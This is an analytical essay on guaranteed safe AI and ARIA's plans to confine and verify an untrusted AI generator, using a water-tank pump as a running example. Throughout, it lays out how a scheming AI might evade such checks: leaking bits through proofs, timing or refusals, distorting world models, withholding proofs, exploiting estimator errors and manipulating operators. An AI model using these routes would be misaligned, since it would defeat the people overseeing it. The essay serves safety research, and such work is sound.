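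Another commenter doubted that the limit could be made small enough to matter, because a smaller permitted leak requires more computation. He thought a leak of about one bit per sentence might be feasible, or a thousand bits over a thousand sentences. At Dalrymple's preferred rate, leaking that much would take 500 days. A thousand bits is about 200 letters, so such a limit would prevent an AI from smuggling out a copy of itself but not from sending a short set of instructions.

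### Who writes the world model

All these proposals assume a sound world model and a good specification. Skalse had mentioned in the announcement that an AI would probably have to generate the world model. Critics soon argued that generating it was the harder part of the work, and it is also the part where a malicious AI would be most difficult to catch.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, posted on LessWrong in August 2024, Andrew Dickson accepted that better AI would help with finding proofs. He thought the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling the world and stating what counts as harm, and he saw much less evidence that AI would make a decisive difference there. His main example was a proof that a given DNA sequence cannot harm people. He noted that in 2022 researchers simulated a very simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of simulated time. He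 argued that predicting the effects of a new virus precisely would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells over years.

Tegmark and Omohundro had hoped that AGI would overcome such obstacles. Dickson replied that AGI means roughly human-expert ability, and that human experts had already spent something like millions of hours on these problems. He did not find it obvious that many more experts of the same quality would transform the situation. He therefore expected major help, if any, to come only from superintelligence, when it would be too late.

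The prediction about timing is the weaker part of this argument. Increasing a field's expert labour by several orders of magnitude is a very large change, and Dickson gave no strong reason to think that it would achieve little. His point about where the help is needed is stronger, and it has a consequence for malicious generators that he did not state. An AI that writes the tank model can set the minimum demand at 4 cubic metres an hour even when it has information that a factory is about to close, and a proof checker will not detect the deception.

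Dalrymple's programme thesis had dealt with this by keeping the AIs that help write models near human level and having people audit their work. If Dickson is right that only a superhuman AI can write adequate models, that arrangement fails, because people cannot reliably audit a superhuman AI's work. An AI that understands human biology well enough to predict which sequences are harmful would also know how to design a harmful one, so it would be dangerous before anyone had produced a proof.

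A reader raised a related worry in a second discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, this one on LessWrong. He argued that a world model used to decide whether an AI's program is safe to run has to distinguish harmless code from code that contains a zero-day, a security flaw that defenders don't yet know about. If it can't, a cautious safety check will block all code. He thought drawing this distinction would probably take nearly as much intelligence as the AI has.

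A defender of the approach answered that the model needs to predict only the variables in the specification, and only for outputs that the AI might produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the whole climate. Likewise, proving that an AI never communicates outside a trusted channel might not require a very detailed model. The critic replied that safety-relevant variables can depend on almost anything, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting everything else. The defender's argument is stronger for specifications about confinement, because people can build simple surroundings for the AI. The critic's objection has more force once the AI's output affects people or other computers.

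They also discussed whether an AI that serves as the world model might be scheming. The defender thought this unlikely unless people had trained it to act in the world or to model something that schemes, such as a human. But he agreed that a guarantee would need some additional property, such as a world model that people can read.

People would need less help from AI if they settled for a narrower guarantee. A commenter under Dickson's post complained that he had exaggerated the task, since Dalrymple and colleagues had written of DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. People could check that without simulating a human body. But a malicious AI could design a pathogen that the guarantee doesn't cover. The specifications people can write without powerful AI are often the easiest for a powerful AI to get around.

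Zac Hatfield-Dodds reached a similar conclusion about world models from his experience with software testing. He maintains Hypothesis, a testing library used by about a million developers, by his estimate. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that a proof relative to a world model hasn't solved the safety problem but has "just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough, and he would rather they spent the time studying the threats directly. He did not discuss AI-written models, but if the problem has moved to the model, an AI that writes the model has to be trustworthy.

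He also said that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to prove anything useful about its weights, so people cannot avoid the difficulty by verifying the generator itself. He considered AI that only supplies tools or answers an unstable arrangement, because a user can ask it for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, and have a short program carry out the reply and ask again. Containment therefore has to restrict the generator's users as well as the generator.

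### Replies to Dickson

Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific comments but disagreed with his conclusions. He wrote that people can design systems to be provably safe, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. He also quoted experts who expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, a forecast that turned out to be cautious. Late that August, Omohundro (2024) told a mailing list in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* that he had seen a lot of misunderstanding and scepticism in these discussions.

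In the same exchange, he restated the broad claim almost unchanged. He wrote that once trusted systems had checked the proofs, they could "safely use the designs or actions from an untrusted AI." But a design that meets its specified goals may also do other things.

A commenter who called himself a great proponent of proof-carrying code explained that a proof can show that a program behaves as intended, even under attack, but that showing the program is no threat to anything else is a different problem. His example was a sequence of apparently innocent requests that triggers an unknown bug in some old database server on the internet. A malicious generator could look for such a sequence, and to rule it out, the proof would have to cover every system the program might contact, including flaws that nobody has discovered.

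Omohundro was more cautious when another commenter suggested that a hostile AGI could ignore protected infrastructure and build its own, underground or off the planet. He called the issue "potentially huge". His broad claim depended on worldwide containment, because his designs for a safe world required all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure. Nobody had built that infrastructure, and he thought the risk would be greatest before it existed. He also expected a powerful adversary to search for flaws in people's models of physics, though he thought known physics was accurate enough to limit what it could exploit.

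Agustín Martinez Suñé objected to a different part of Dickson's post, the claim that most proponents expected proofs of a zero per cent failure rate. He pointed out that the position paper calls for a quantifiable bound on the probability of failure and allows several kinds of verification besides formal proof. He thought the ambitious goal was worth setting even if its strongest version turned out to be impossible, because it gives people a way to assess current methods.

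His correction is accurate, but it is little reassurance if the generator is hostile. Dickson replied that for the most serious threats the bound would have to be extremely low, because adversaries look for the remaining failures and a single one can be catastrophic. Suppose each accepted design may carry up to a 1 per cent chance of disaster. An honest AI's designs will usually be well below that limit, but a malicious AI can make every design reach it. After a hundred designs at the limit, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 per cent if the risks are independent. With Dalrymple's example limit of one in ten thousand, it is about 1 per cent. Both figures also assume a sound world model, so they are of little use if the malicious AI helped to write it.

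In the discussion about self-driving cars, the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich suggested a more modest name for the field, "provable safety modulo assumptions". He proposed listing the assumptions explicitly and measuring progress by how far researchers could shrink the list. The post's writer liked the idea and added the phrase to his title.

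## ARIA's plans to confine and check the generator, 2024 to 2025

By August 2024, while critics were raising these objections, Dalrymple had revised the thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Both versions are headed v1.1, but ARIA filed the revised one as V1.2. Dalrymple changed the subtitle from "constructing guaranteed safety" to "Constructing safety by design". He had first written that the programme would channel AI's potential "not only responsibly, but legibly and verifiably so", but in the revision he wrote only "responsibly".

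The softer wording fits the new content, because Dalrymple still planned to have a program check an AI's proofs but now also accepted some evidence weaker than a proof.

### From a draft model to a working controller

The workflow starts with a frontier model, which engineers copy and fine-tune for several jobs. Some copies help experts write the world model and the safety specification. These copies discuss risks and benefits with the people affected, question scientists, and extract figures from papers, spreadsheets and charts. They then propose changes, called patches, to a shared model.

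One of their jobs is to clean up data, which gives a dishonest AI a chance to distort the model. Suppose the water-tank records include a public holiday when the town drew only 2 cubic metres in an hour. The AI could propose deleting that reading as a faulty measurement. The model would then keep its minimum demand of 4 cubic metres an hour, and every later proof would rest on a false assumption.

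The two safeguards come from the original thesis. These copies are limited to roughly human level, and people review every patch. Dalrymple's April 2025 call for proposals changed the limit to "(sub-)human-level". Reviewers check patches much as programmers check changes to a program, and the modelling language has to be readable by people. A reviewer who sees the deleted reading can ask what happened that day.

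Human review is the stronger safeguard, but it depends on the reviewers' attention. An AI of human ability can still propose patches much faster than people can read them, and reviewers can easily miss one bad deletion among thousands of good corrections. Dalrymple suggested that the AIs might also discuss parts of the model with one another. This would help with the workload, but if the original frontier model is dishonest, its copies may approve each other's bad patches.

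On the other side of the workflow, where the human-level limit does not apply, engineers retrain another copy to become the controller. They reward it for being easy to verify as well as for doing its job. A further copy searches for a certificate that the controller meets the specification, and a formally verified checker accepts or rejects it. When a proof fails, the checking software can return a counterexample, which engineers use in further training.

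The checker stops a dishonest prover from passing off a false proof, but the prover can also do harm by withholding true ones. If engineers train twenty acceptable pump controllers, the prover could supply a proof only for the one it prefers. The other nineteen would seem too hard to verify, and the town would get the prover's choice. A second, unrelated prover could try the controllers left without proofs, but Dalrymple's diagram has only one proof search.

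After the checker accepts a certificate, people still decide whether to deploy the controller. Dalrymple wanted groups with different interests to compare the risk limit with the expected benefits. They could refuse a controller that meets its specification but is plainly a bad idea. They would be less likely to notice a hidden flaw, because they would know the controller mainly through its test runs and certified risk limit.

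The proof concerns a mathematical function, but a program running on a computer controls the pump, and that program may not compute the same function. Dalrymple hoped for software that would turn a verified network into a program with high assurance that it computes exactly the function in the proof, but he listed this as a stretch goal. Without such software, anyone who can alter the program after the check, including an AI with access to the computer, can bypass the proof.

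### What "gatekeeper" means

ARIA calls this arrangement a gatekeeper, but its documents use the word in two ways. Sometimes it means only the gate between an AI and the world, which lets through only verified outputs. Dalrymple used it this way when he described a safeguard that "formally verifies proof certificates". At other times it means the whole workflow, including the AIs. In the same thesis, he gave the gatekeeper three AI components, including one that searches for the proofs and one that becomes the controller. The April 2025 call also includes the components that propose plans in the gatekeeper.

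People must trust the gatekeeper because it controls what gets through. But if the gatekeeper is the whole workflow, it includes the generator, and the scheme was designed so that people would not have to trust the generator. The claim that "the gatekeeper is trustworthy" is therefore reasonable for the checker, the audited model and the specification, but has much less support when applied to everything ARIA called the gatekeeper.

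### Checking each action before it happens

Proving in advance that a controller is safe in every situation can take too much computation. Dalrymple therefore allowed an alternative, in which a verifier checks each action just before the controller takes it. He cited *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021). CPS, or cyber-physical systems, are physical systems under computer control, such as aircraft and power grids.

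In the older simplex architecture, an unverified controller normally runs the system, and a decision module switches to a simpler, verified backup controller if danger is near. Mehmood and colleagues showed that the backup controller doesn't need to be verified either. In their design, the decision module always keeps a recovery plan that it has already checked. Its only test for a new command is whether the command comes with a new recovery plan that starts with that command and stays safe from then on.

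The pump makes a simple example. If the only requirement is that the tank never overflows, a good recovery plan is to turn the pump off and leave it off, because the volume can then only fall. Every hour goes as follows:

1. The AI reads the gauge and proposes "on" or "off" for the next hour.
2. The backup controller extends the proposal into a plan, such as "on for an hour, then off for good".
3. The decision module checks the plan against the world model. An hour of pumping adds at most 12 − 4 = 8 cubic metres, so this plan passes if the tank holds 92 or less. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the plan from the previous hour.
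4. The module sends the first command of its current plan to the pump and stores the rest.
5. The pump obeys for an hour, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose the tank holds 84 cubic metres, demand is low, and the AI always proposes "on". The module allows it at 84 and again at 92, which fills the tank to exactly 100. The third proposal could raise the volume to 108, so the module rejects it and follows its stored plan, which turns the pump off. The volume falls to 96, where the module rejects "on" again, and then to 92, where it accepts it.

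Checking during operation also leaves less of the pump's capacity unused. A schedule fixed a day ahead has to allow for low demand in every hour, so from a starting volume of 60 it can include at most 11 hours of pumping. With hourly checks, the module can take into account how much water the town has actually used. If demand stays at 9 all day, it can permit 20 hours of pumping.

Mehmood and colleagues proved by induction that the system stays safe whatever either controller outputs, as long as the decision module starts with a safe plan and accepts only safe plans. The rest of a safe plan is still safe after its first command, and the module replaces its plan only with another safe one, so it always has a safe plan to follow. They tested the method on simulated groups of F-16 aircraft flown by imperfect neural networks. Two aircraft collided when flown by the networks alone, but with the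 module, fifteen aircraft crossed paths and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

The theorem holds for every possible controller, just as the soundness of a proof checker holds for every possible prover. Even a malicious controller cannot flood the town through its commands, but it can still leave the town without water, because the specification forbids only overflow.

Engineers could add a rule that the tank must always hold at least 10 cubic metres. Turning the pump off permanently would then no longer be a safe recovery plan, and no other fixed list of commands would work for long. Demand can be anywhere from 4 to 9 cubic metres an hour, so the range of possible volumes widens by 5 cubic metres every hour. After 18 hours, it would be as wide as the whole allowed range of 10 to 100 cubic metres.

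A backup controller that reads the gauge solves this. It might run the pump whenever the tank holds less than 50 cubic metres and stop it otherwise, which keeps the volume within both limits indefinitely. The module could then let the AI turn the pump on at any volume up to 92, and off at any volume down to 19. This is closer to Dalrymple's version, in which the verifier must establish before each action that a backup controller could still very likely bring the system back to safety.

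The theorem covers the commands the controllers send, but not what the controllers might do to the computer they run on. Mehmood and colleagues were worried about faulty software, and suggested giving the controllers their own hardware so that a fault in one could not crash an operating system it shared with other components. A hostile controller, however, would have a strong reason to attack the decision module, so the theorem is useful against such a controller only if some form of containment protects the module.

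### When the world model is wrong

The decision module relies on the world model as much as a proof does. If a factory closed and demand fell to 2 cubic metres an hour, the module would still let the pump start when the tank held 92 cubic metres, and an hour later the tank would need to hold 102.

Dalrymple's answer was a runtime monitor, which compares incoming measurements with the model, especially with the assumptions behind a safety proof. With the pump on and demand at 2, the volume goes from 92 to 93 cubic metres in six minutes, while the most the model predicts is 92.8. A monitor that reads the gauge every six minutes can raise the alarm while the tank still has room for 7 cubic metres, but one that reads it every hour would be too late.

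The alarm is useful only if the backup does not depend on the same mistaken assumption. Turning the pump off prevents overflow at any level of demand, so it works even when the estimate of demand is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues had recommended this kind of backup in their example of a self-driving car, where the backup system would have a shorter specification than the main system and assume less about the road. In the revised thesis, Dalrymple asked for a backup that is safe in a wider range of situations, even if it performs less well.

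A monitor would do less against an AI that has found another way to act. If the AI persuaded an operator to run the pump by hand, the volume would rise when the model predicted a fall, and the monitor would raise the alarm. But the backup could only stop the pump, and the operator could start it again. If the AI did something that doesn't affect the tank, such as copying files from the water company's computers, the gauge wouldn't register it.

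Dalrymple also asked for controllers with finite-horizon guarantees, which cover only a set period, such as a day or a week. This suits a world model that grows less reliable with time. If the chance of a modelling error is one in a thousand per hour, the probability of a safe week is at least 84.5 per cent under the formula Dalrymple and colleagues gave.

Renewing the proof weekly for a year gives the same lower bound, about 0.02 per cent, as one year-long proof would. Shorter periods help because people can correct the model between them. Before each renewal, they should look for new evidence about the world as well as run the checker again.

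The proof's time limit also matters if the controller might be designed to cause harm, because a controller could satisfy a proof covering 168 hours and then flood the town in hour 169. The guarantee is safe to rely on only if something makes the controller stop on time, such as a backup that takes over unless a new certificate arrives.

### Estimates that are right only in the limit

The earlier plan required the AI to supply a proof that the probability of breaking the specification was below some limit. Dalrymple's largest concession in the revised thesis was to also accept estimates with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees", provided they incorporated adversarial training, meaning training against a deliberate search for failures.

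Let p be the true probability of failure according to the world model. A sound bound is a number b for which someone has proved that p ≤ b. An asymptotically correct method instead gives an estimate pₙ after n units of computation, with the promise that

pₙ → p as n → ∞.

This promise gives no information about the error after any particular amount of computation. An estimate can be zero for the first trillion steps, then jump to the right answer, and still satisfy the definition.

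Dalrymple and colleagues had ranked verifiers from level 0, with no guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. The revised thesis accepts levels 7 to 9:

- **Level 9** is a sound bound, with a proof as the clearest case.
- **Level 8** is an estimate whose possible error people can calculate after a finite amount of computation.
- **Level 7** is an estimate that becomes correct only in the limit, together with a search that concentrates on the likeliest failures.

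Suppose engineers assign probabilities to different patterns of demand, and a controller floods the town on one day in 10,000. Simple sampling can reach level 8. If 30,000 randomly simulated days pass without a flood, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. At level 7, they might train a neural network to predict the failure rate directly. More training brings its estimate closer to the true rate, but nobody can tell how close the current estimate is.

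Dalrymple allowed this because, he wrote, exact reasoning about a world model may be intractable, and it was uncertain whether black-box AI could find the proofs he wanted. A neural network's estimate may also be fast enough to use before each action, when a proof would take too long.

The change also fits the definition of guaranteed safe AI published by Dalrymple and colleagues, which is broad enough to include asymptotic guarantees. But they had also written that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, and ARIA, where Dalrymple was programme director, was accepting level 7.

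If the generator is dishonest, using an estimator instead of a sound checker loses more assurance than the ranking suggests. Repeated attempts do not help an AI get past a sound checker, but an estimator makes errors, and an AI that can submit many plans may find them. If the estimator wrongly passes one dangerous plan in a thousand and its errors are independent, an AI that submits 5,000 different dangerous plans has a better than 99 per cent chance of getting at least one through. An AI that understands how the estimator works would need far fewer attempts.

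The adversarial search is meant to find such plans before the generator does, so it has to be at least as good at finding failures as the generator is at exploiting them. It would be unreliable if it came from the same frontier model as the generator and that model was dishonest. Dalrymple's condition about adversarial training is therefore essential, but the April 2025 call omits it from its description of the verification work, which mentions only guarantees that are asymptotic in computing resources.

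Dalrymple kept one protection against cheating. Some of the new methods would use random numbers, and a dishonest AI could pick numbers that make a dangerous plan look safe. He proposed that the AI hand over a full record of its calculation. A checker would confirm that every step is valid and that the random numbers came from a public source that the AI does not control. The AI would also have to commit to its plan before the numbers appeared, because otherwise it could keep adjusting the plan until the numbers made it look safe.

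Such a record proves that the AI did the calculation honestly, but the answer can still be wrong if the calculation stopped too early. The narrow claim still applies to the record, but the record establishes less about the plan than a proof would. Dalrymple changed one sentence in the thesis accordingly. Where he had written that people could have the satisfaction of specifications "quantitatively verified", he now wrote "quantified with at least asymptotic correctness".

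### An £18 million laboratory

ARIA planned to give a single organisation £18m to develop all the AI components, but Dalrymple's programme later cancelled the grant. ARIA first looked for interested people and organisations through *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* (TA2 is the programme's second technical area, machine learning). In April 2025 it offered up to five teams a total of £1m to write full proposals over three and a half months. Dalrymple's call of June 2025 opened the competition for the main grant to everyone.

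The organisation had to be a non-profit based in the UK, with at least £3.6m in funding commitments from elsewhere. For-profit companies and universities could set up a separate non-profit but could not host the work themselves, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. The organisation needed a diverse board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about developing, deploying and releasing the technology served humanity at large. The board's remit covered algorithms, trained models, code and online access. Applicants could write up to 40 pages on organisational questions but only 10 on technical ones. ARIA warned that it might fund nobody.

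ARIA wanted the work to take place in a secure environment, with serious measures against leaks of model weights (the numbers that encode what an AI has learned) and even of concrete algorithmic ideas. Dalrymple's thesis lists strict confidentiality agreements and rules about staff devices as examples, and the 2025 calls refer applicants to a RAND report on protecting model weights.

Most of this was meant to prevent theft and misuse. Dalrymple wrote in the thesis that the work, if successful, "would substantially facilitate AI misuse", and that its results must not spread irreversibly. His concern makes sense, because a method for making AI reliably obey any specification would also make it obey a malicious one. The April 2025 call's section on governance and security gives the same reason and does not mention that the AI itself might try to escape or deceive the staff.

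The 2025 calls also show that ARIA meant to contain the AI. The caption to the workflow diagram in the April call describes a highly advanced AI that is "unsafe to deploy directly" but that people can use "if securely boxed". The June call describes a secure production facility "where frontier AI capabilities remain contained" and which would release only narrower applications with mathematical guarantees. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple had allowed a superhuman proof search but justified the secure environment only by the risk of misuse. ARIA was therefore more explicit about containing the generator in 2025, although Dalrymple and colleagues had already discussed doing so in 2024.

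ARIA asked for much less detail about this kind of containment. Its four technical objectives were to build world models, reason about them, verify plans and train controllers, and none was to build or test the box. One of the nine organisational questions was about security, and ARIA left applicants to say what needed protection. ARIA's questions did not cover how applicants would limit what a hostile AI could send out, who would be allowed to read its outputs, or what would make them shut it down.

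Some measures would serve both purposes. A strict limit on the data leaving the building makes it harder for a spy to steal the weights and for an AI to send out a copy of itself. Other measures would not. A confidentiality agreement binds employees but cannot constrain an AI, and a board that reviews releases for misuse would consider what a customer might do with a controller rather than whether the AI has hidden something in it.

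The April caption includes one requirement aimed at hidden messages. The boxed AI would have to supply certificates of the "correctness and uniqueness" of its solutions. Dalrymple had started from this case, in which only one answer is acceptable, in October 2024.

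## The 2025 reply to critics: containing the AI and limiting its answers

Nora Ammann, one of the position paper's seventeen authors, had publicly argued for requiring unique solutions before ARIA's April call. Her early 2025 reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, answered objections she had met in conversation, on social media and in two longer sources, Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. She wrote that discussions with Dalrymple had informed many of her ideas, but that she was not speaking for all the paper's authors.

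### A container for an AI that nobody trusts

Some critics had said that guaranteed safe AI would do little about the most serious risks, even if it worked. Ammann replied that it is for AI systems more capable than those that could significantly help malicious people cause large-scale harm, but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles through computation alone. An AI in this range might manipulate anyone who talks to it, copy itself to computers outside the company, or do research to improve itself. She wrote that the approach is concerned with "building a high security containment solution" from which people can still get useful information, and that it does not try to change the AI's goals.

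In a footnote, she compared this with AI control, research on how to use a powerful AI safely even if it is working against its users. She wrote that both approaches try to contain an untrusted AI and use it without necessarily aligning it.

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues had called their approach agnostic about boxing methods, and their definition of a guarantee did not include boxing. Ammann kept that definition, and her summary of the paper lists the same three components: world model, specification and verifier. But while a reader of the 2024 paper could take containment as optional, in Ammann's reply the components together serve as a container, and the verifier controls which answers leave it.

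This was mostly a change of emphasis, since the paper had already suggested letting the AI that searches for proofs interact only with a theorem prover. But the paper had left open whether an uncontained AI could count as safe if its outputs came with valid proofs. Ammann's reply implies that it could not, because she thought an AI at this level might be unsafe to interact with directly. Shallow Review's overview of the research, *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, has since listed "secure containers" as one way the approach might help.

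Ammann also did not extend the claim that people need not trust the AI to arbitrarily intelligent systems. In their 2023 manifesto, Tegmark and Omohundro had relied on proofs, which hold however intelligent a system becomes. But a container is a physical object, and its designers can defend only against the physics they know. An AI that discovered an unknown way to send signals from a computer chip could get around even the best design, and Ammann did not claim that her approach would contain it.

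She said little about how to build the box itself. Her concrete proposal was about what should come out of it.

### One answer or none

Critics had told Ammann that a highly intelligent AI could smuggle dangerous effects into a verified solution, for instance by hiding messages in it. In May 2024, Dalrymple had proposed training the AI to avoid needless complexity and biased choices. Ammann instead proposed requiring the AI to prove that its solution is correct and that no other solution exists.

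Let S(x) mean that x solves the task and meets the safety specification, according to the world model. A correctness proof establishes S(x). A uniqueness proof establishes that

for every y, if S(y), then y = x.

An AI that has to supply both proofs can only hand over x or decline. A choice between two options conveys at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, whatever the AI wants and however clever it is. Encryption doesn't help the AI get around this limit, because the limit comes from the number of possible outputs and doesn't rely on anyone recognising a message.

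If K answers are acceptable, the AI has K + 1 options, counting refusal, and can convey at most log₂(K + 1) bits each time people use it. Over N uses there are (K + 1)^N possible sequences of outputs, so the total is at most

N × log₂(K + 1) bits.

With one acceptable answer, a thousand uses can convey at most 1,000 bits. With 1,023, each use can convey 10 bits, so a thousand uses can convey 10,000 bits, about a page of text. Reducing the number of answers about a thousandfold therefore shortens the longest possible message only tenfold.

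The remaining bit comes from refusals. To send close to 1,000 bits in a thousand uses, the AI would have to refuse about half the time, which its users would notice. If they retired it for good at its tenth refusal, there would be fewer than 2^78 possible patterns of answers and refusals over a thousand uses, so the AI could convey less than 78 bits, or about 15 letters. But they would also retire an honest AI that failed on ten hard problems.

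Uniqueness limits the AI's choices as well as its messages. If only one pump schedule passes the check, the AI cannot choose the most expensive schedule or one that suits some plan of its own. It also cannot selectively leave out part of its answer, as Collman had feared, because an incomplete answer would be a different answer and would fail.

### Proving that nothing else passes

Proving that a correct answer is the only one requires ruling out every alternative. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a few minutes by looking at its rows, columns and boxes, but showing that no other grid fits the same clues takes much more work.

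In some problems, such as the red-and-green colouring of a network, the alternatives are easy to rule out. If every point is connected to the rest and the user fixes the colour of one point, each line determines the colour of the next point, so at most one colouring is possible.

The water tank is harder, because many schedules keep it from overflowing. The engineers could ask for the cheapest acceptable schedule and settle ties by taking whichever comes first in a fixed list. If any schedule is acceptable, exactly one then qualifies. To prove that a schedule is the right one, the AI has to show that every cheaper schedule breaks the specification, and so does every equally cheap one that comes earlier in the list. A program can try every schedule for one pump, but ten pumps have far too many, so the proof has to rule out enormous groups of schedules at once. Computer scientists generally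 believe that for some problems of this kind every proof is impractically long, even though any single answer is easy to check.

In many physical settings, there is also no unique answer until engineers decide how to round. For example, a valve might work equally well at 40.01 or 40.02 per cent open.

Ammann allowed for a less rigorous version in case uniqueness was too hard to prove. Instead of requiring a single solution, people could put an upper limit on the entropy of the AI's choice. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is:

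H = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x),

where P(x) is the probability that the AI chooses option x, with refusal as one of the options. If 1,024 options are equally likely, H is 10 bits. If the AI picks one standard schedule 99 per cent of the time and spreads the remaining 1 per cent evenly over the other 1,023 options, H is only about 0.18 bits, or 181 bits over a thousand uses.

Ammann did not explain how people would establish such a limit. They cannot see the AI's probabilities from an answer, and an AI can behave predictably for months before it starts sending messages. Entropy is also an average, so a single answer can convey far more than the 0.18 bits in the example. This happens when the AI chooses an unusual option, each of which has a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

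A limit on entropy also differs from the limit Dalrymple had sketched in October 2024, which measured how far the AI's choices depart from a fair random choice. An AI that always sends the same schedule has zero entropy but departs as far as possible from a fair choice, which matters if it settled on a harmful schedule before anyone started using it. An AI that chooses fairly at random has the highest possible entropy and no departure. Limiting the number of acceptable answers bounds both measures, because with K answers and the option to refuse, neither can exceed log₂(K + 1). It also requires knowledge only of the specification, not of how the AI tends to choose.

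Omohundro described a limit of this kind in a comment under Ammann's post, though he did not present it as one. He explained that he and Tegmark had assumed that a biosafety board would approve a list of DNA sequences and that the synthesiser would make nothing else. They had never expected a program to work out which sequences are safe for humans. If the list has a million entries, an AI placing an order can convey just under 20 bits, and nobody has to prove that any order is uniquely correct. But the AI cannot order a sequence that people haven't already approved, which rules out much of what they might want it to do in biology.

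### What else leaves the box

Ammann's one-bit limit covers the AI's choice of solution, but the AI also hands over a proof. The same statement usually has many valid proofs. If a proof contains 100 separate pairs of steps that could go in either order, the AI can encode 100 bits by choosing their order. The limit therefore holds only if the proof checker is inside the box and deletes each proof after reading it.

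Deleting the proofs makes independent audits harder for parties who don't trust each other, and Ammann had claimed such audits as another benefit of the approach. The parties could no longer pass the proof around, though each could perhaps install its own checker inside the box and receive only a verdict. Ammann also mentioned using zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to protect sensitive information during an audit. These might help here too, but a trusted program would have to produce them, because an AI could hide a message in the random numbers they use.

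The time an answer takes can also carry a message. If observers can tell apart 1,024 possible moments of reply, the AI can convey 10 bits through its choice of moment, which is more than the 9 bits that people remove by cutting 1,023 acceptable answers to one. To prevent this, the box can release every answer or refusal at a fixed time. One commenter under the post listed energy use and interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI as it computes) as similar leaks. Inspecting an AI's internal activity is one of the few ways to find out whether it is scheming, but researchers who do so might find a message there that the AI intended for them.

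Refusals can influence events as well as carry information. Suppose people respond to each refusal by changing the tie-breaking rule and asking again. The AI can keep refusing until the rule happens to select a schedule it likes. After twenty attempts, it has in effect chosen from up to twenty schedules, even though each question had only one acceptable answer. People can avoid this by deciding in advance how to respond to a refusal and making sure the AI gains nothing by refusing.

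Even with all these leaks closed, the unique answer can be harmful. Suppose the engineers ask for the cheapest schedule that never lets the tank overflow. That schedule leaves the pump off all day. The proof of uniqueness takes one line, since every other schedule runs the pump for at least an hour and costs more. The town runs out of water even though the AI has made no choice and sent no message. A well-meaning AI could at best refuse to answer, because any schedule that kept the town supplied would fail the check.

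### Keeping people in charge of the model

The one-bit limit also assumes that the AI had no part in writing the question. Suppose an AI proposes 500 of the numbers in a world model, and experts would accept any of a thousand nearby values for each. The AI can then convey about 5,000 bits through its choice of values to auditors, whose job is to read the model closely. It may also be able to choose the values so that the only acceptable solution is the one it wants.

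Dickson doubted that AI would help enough with writing world models. In her reply, Ammann limited the AI's role in that work. "Of course, we don't want to fully automate world modelling," she wrote, because that would expose people to the AI's mistakes and to misalignment, such as scheming. She wanted narrow AI systems, trained to be fluent in the modelling language, to assist human experts much as coding assistants help programmers. These systems would suggest parts of a model, propose edits and produce surprising examples that expose gaps. Ideally, people would still be able to audit the whole model.

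This goes further than the rule in Dalrymple's thesis, which kept the AIs that help with models near human level but started them all from a frontier model. A frontier model knows a lot about people, even when engineers limit its abilities. A narrow assistant that has learned little except a modelling language has much less knowledge it could use to scheme. Ammann also explained the restriction more plainly than Dalrymple had.

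She then suggested a use of AI that is hard to reconcile with this limit. AI systems could search the scientific literature for hypotheses, and other AI systems would later weigh these against each other, similar to Bengio's proposal for a cautious "scientist" AI. An AI needs broad knowledge to do this well. Auditors can examine the hypotheses it extracts but will find it much harder to notice one it left out. If the AI skipped a report of the factory's closure, nothing in the tank model would look wrong.

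The limit also weakens Ammann's answer to Dickson. She was relying on AI to speed up modelling far beyond its historical pace, but if people have to understand everything in a model, the work can go only as fast as they can read. Her evidence that AI would help was coding assistants and WorldCoder, an AI system that models its surroundings by writing a program. These made it reasonable to expect better draft models soon, but did not show that people could audit them any faster.

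### Genies in bottles

Much of the uniqueness proposal had appeared fourteen years earlier in two LessWrong posts by Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher. Ammann does not mention them. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano considered locking a dangerous AI in a box and asking it to produce a safe one, which could leave the box only after passing an automatic check. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) discusses the problem of hidden messages.

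The worry goes back at least to 1973, when the computer scientist Butler Lampson considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and owes a fee for using it. If the program calculates the bill, it can hide some of the data in the amount, where the program's owner can read it. Customers can prevent this by calculating the bill themselves and letting the owner only accept or reject it.

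Christiano imagined a brilliant genie that wants to destroy civilisation but is trapped in a bottle and can speak only through a filter its owner controls. A valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis might also contain a threat or a trick, so he had the filter report only whether the genie had supplied a valid proof, which conveys a single bit. The filter would accept messages for ten minutes and always report at the end, so that the genie could not signal through the timing of the report.

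The owner can still recover a whole proof by asking many such questions, each to a new genie. The owner first asks whether there is a proof one symbol long, then two symbols long, and so on until a genie succeeds. The owner then asks whether a proof of that length begins with 0 or, failing that, with 1, and finds each later symbol the same way. The result is the shortest proof that the genies could find, or the first in alphabetical order if there are several. Christiano thought that no genie would have influenced which proof came out.

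This takes about two questions for every bit of the answer. Christiano also described a faster method, which could extract a proof a trillion symbols long in about 80 questions. The last genie sends the entire proof, which is safe only if exactly one message the genie can think of will pass the filter. To arrange this, the owner adds random requirements until a single solution is left. In the tank example, one requirement might be that the pump runs during an even number of the 2nd, 3rd, 7th, 11th and 20th hours. Each rule eliminates about half of the acceptable schedules, so around ten rules will often reduce 1,023 schedules to one, which is then determined by chance rather than by the AI.

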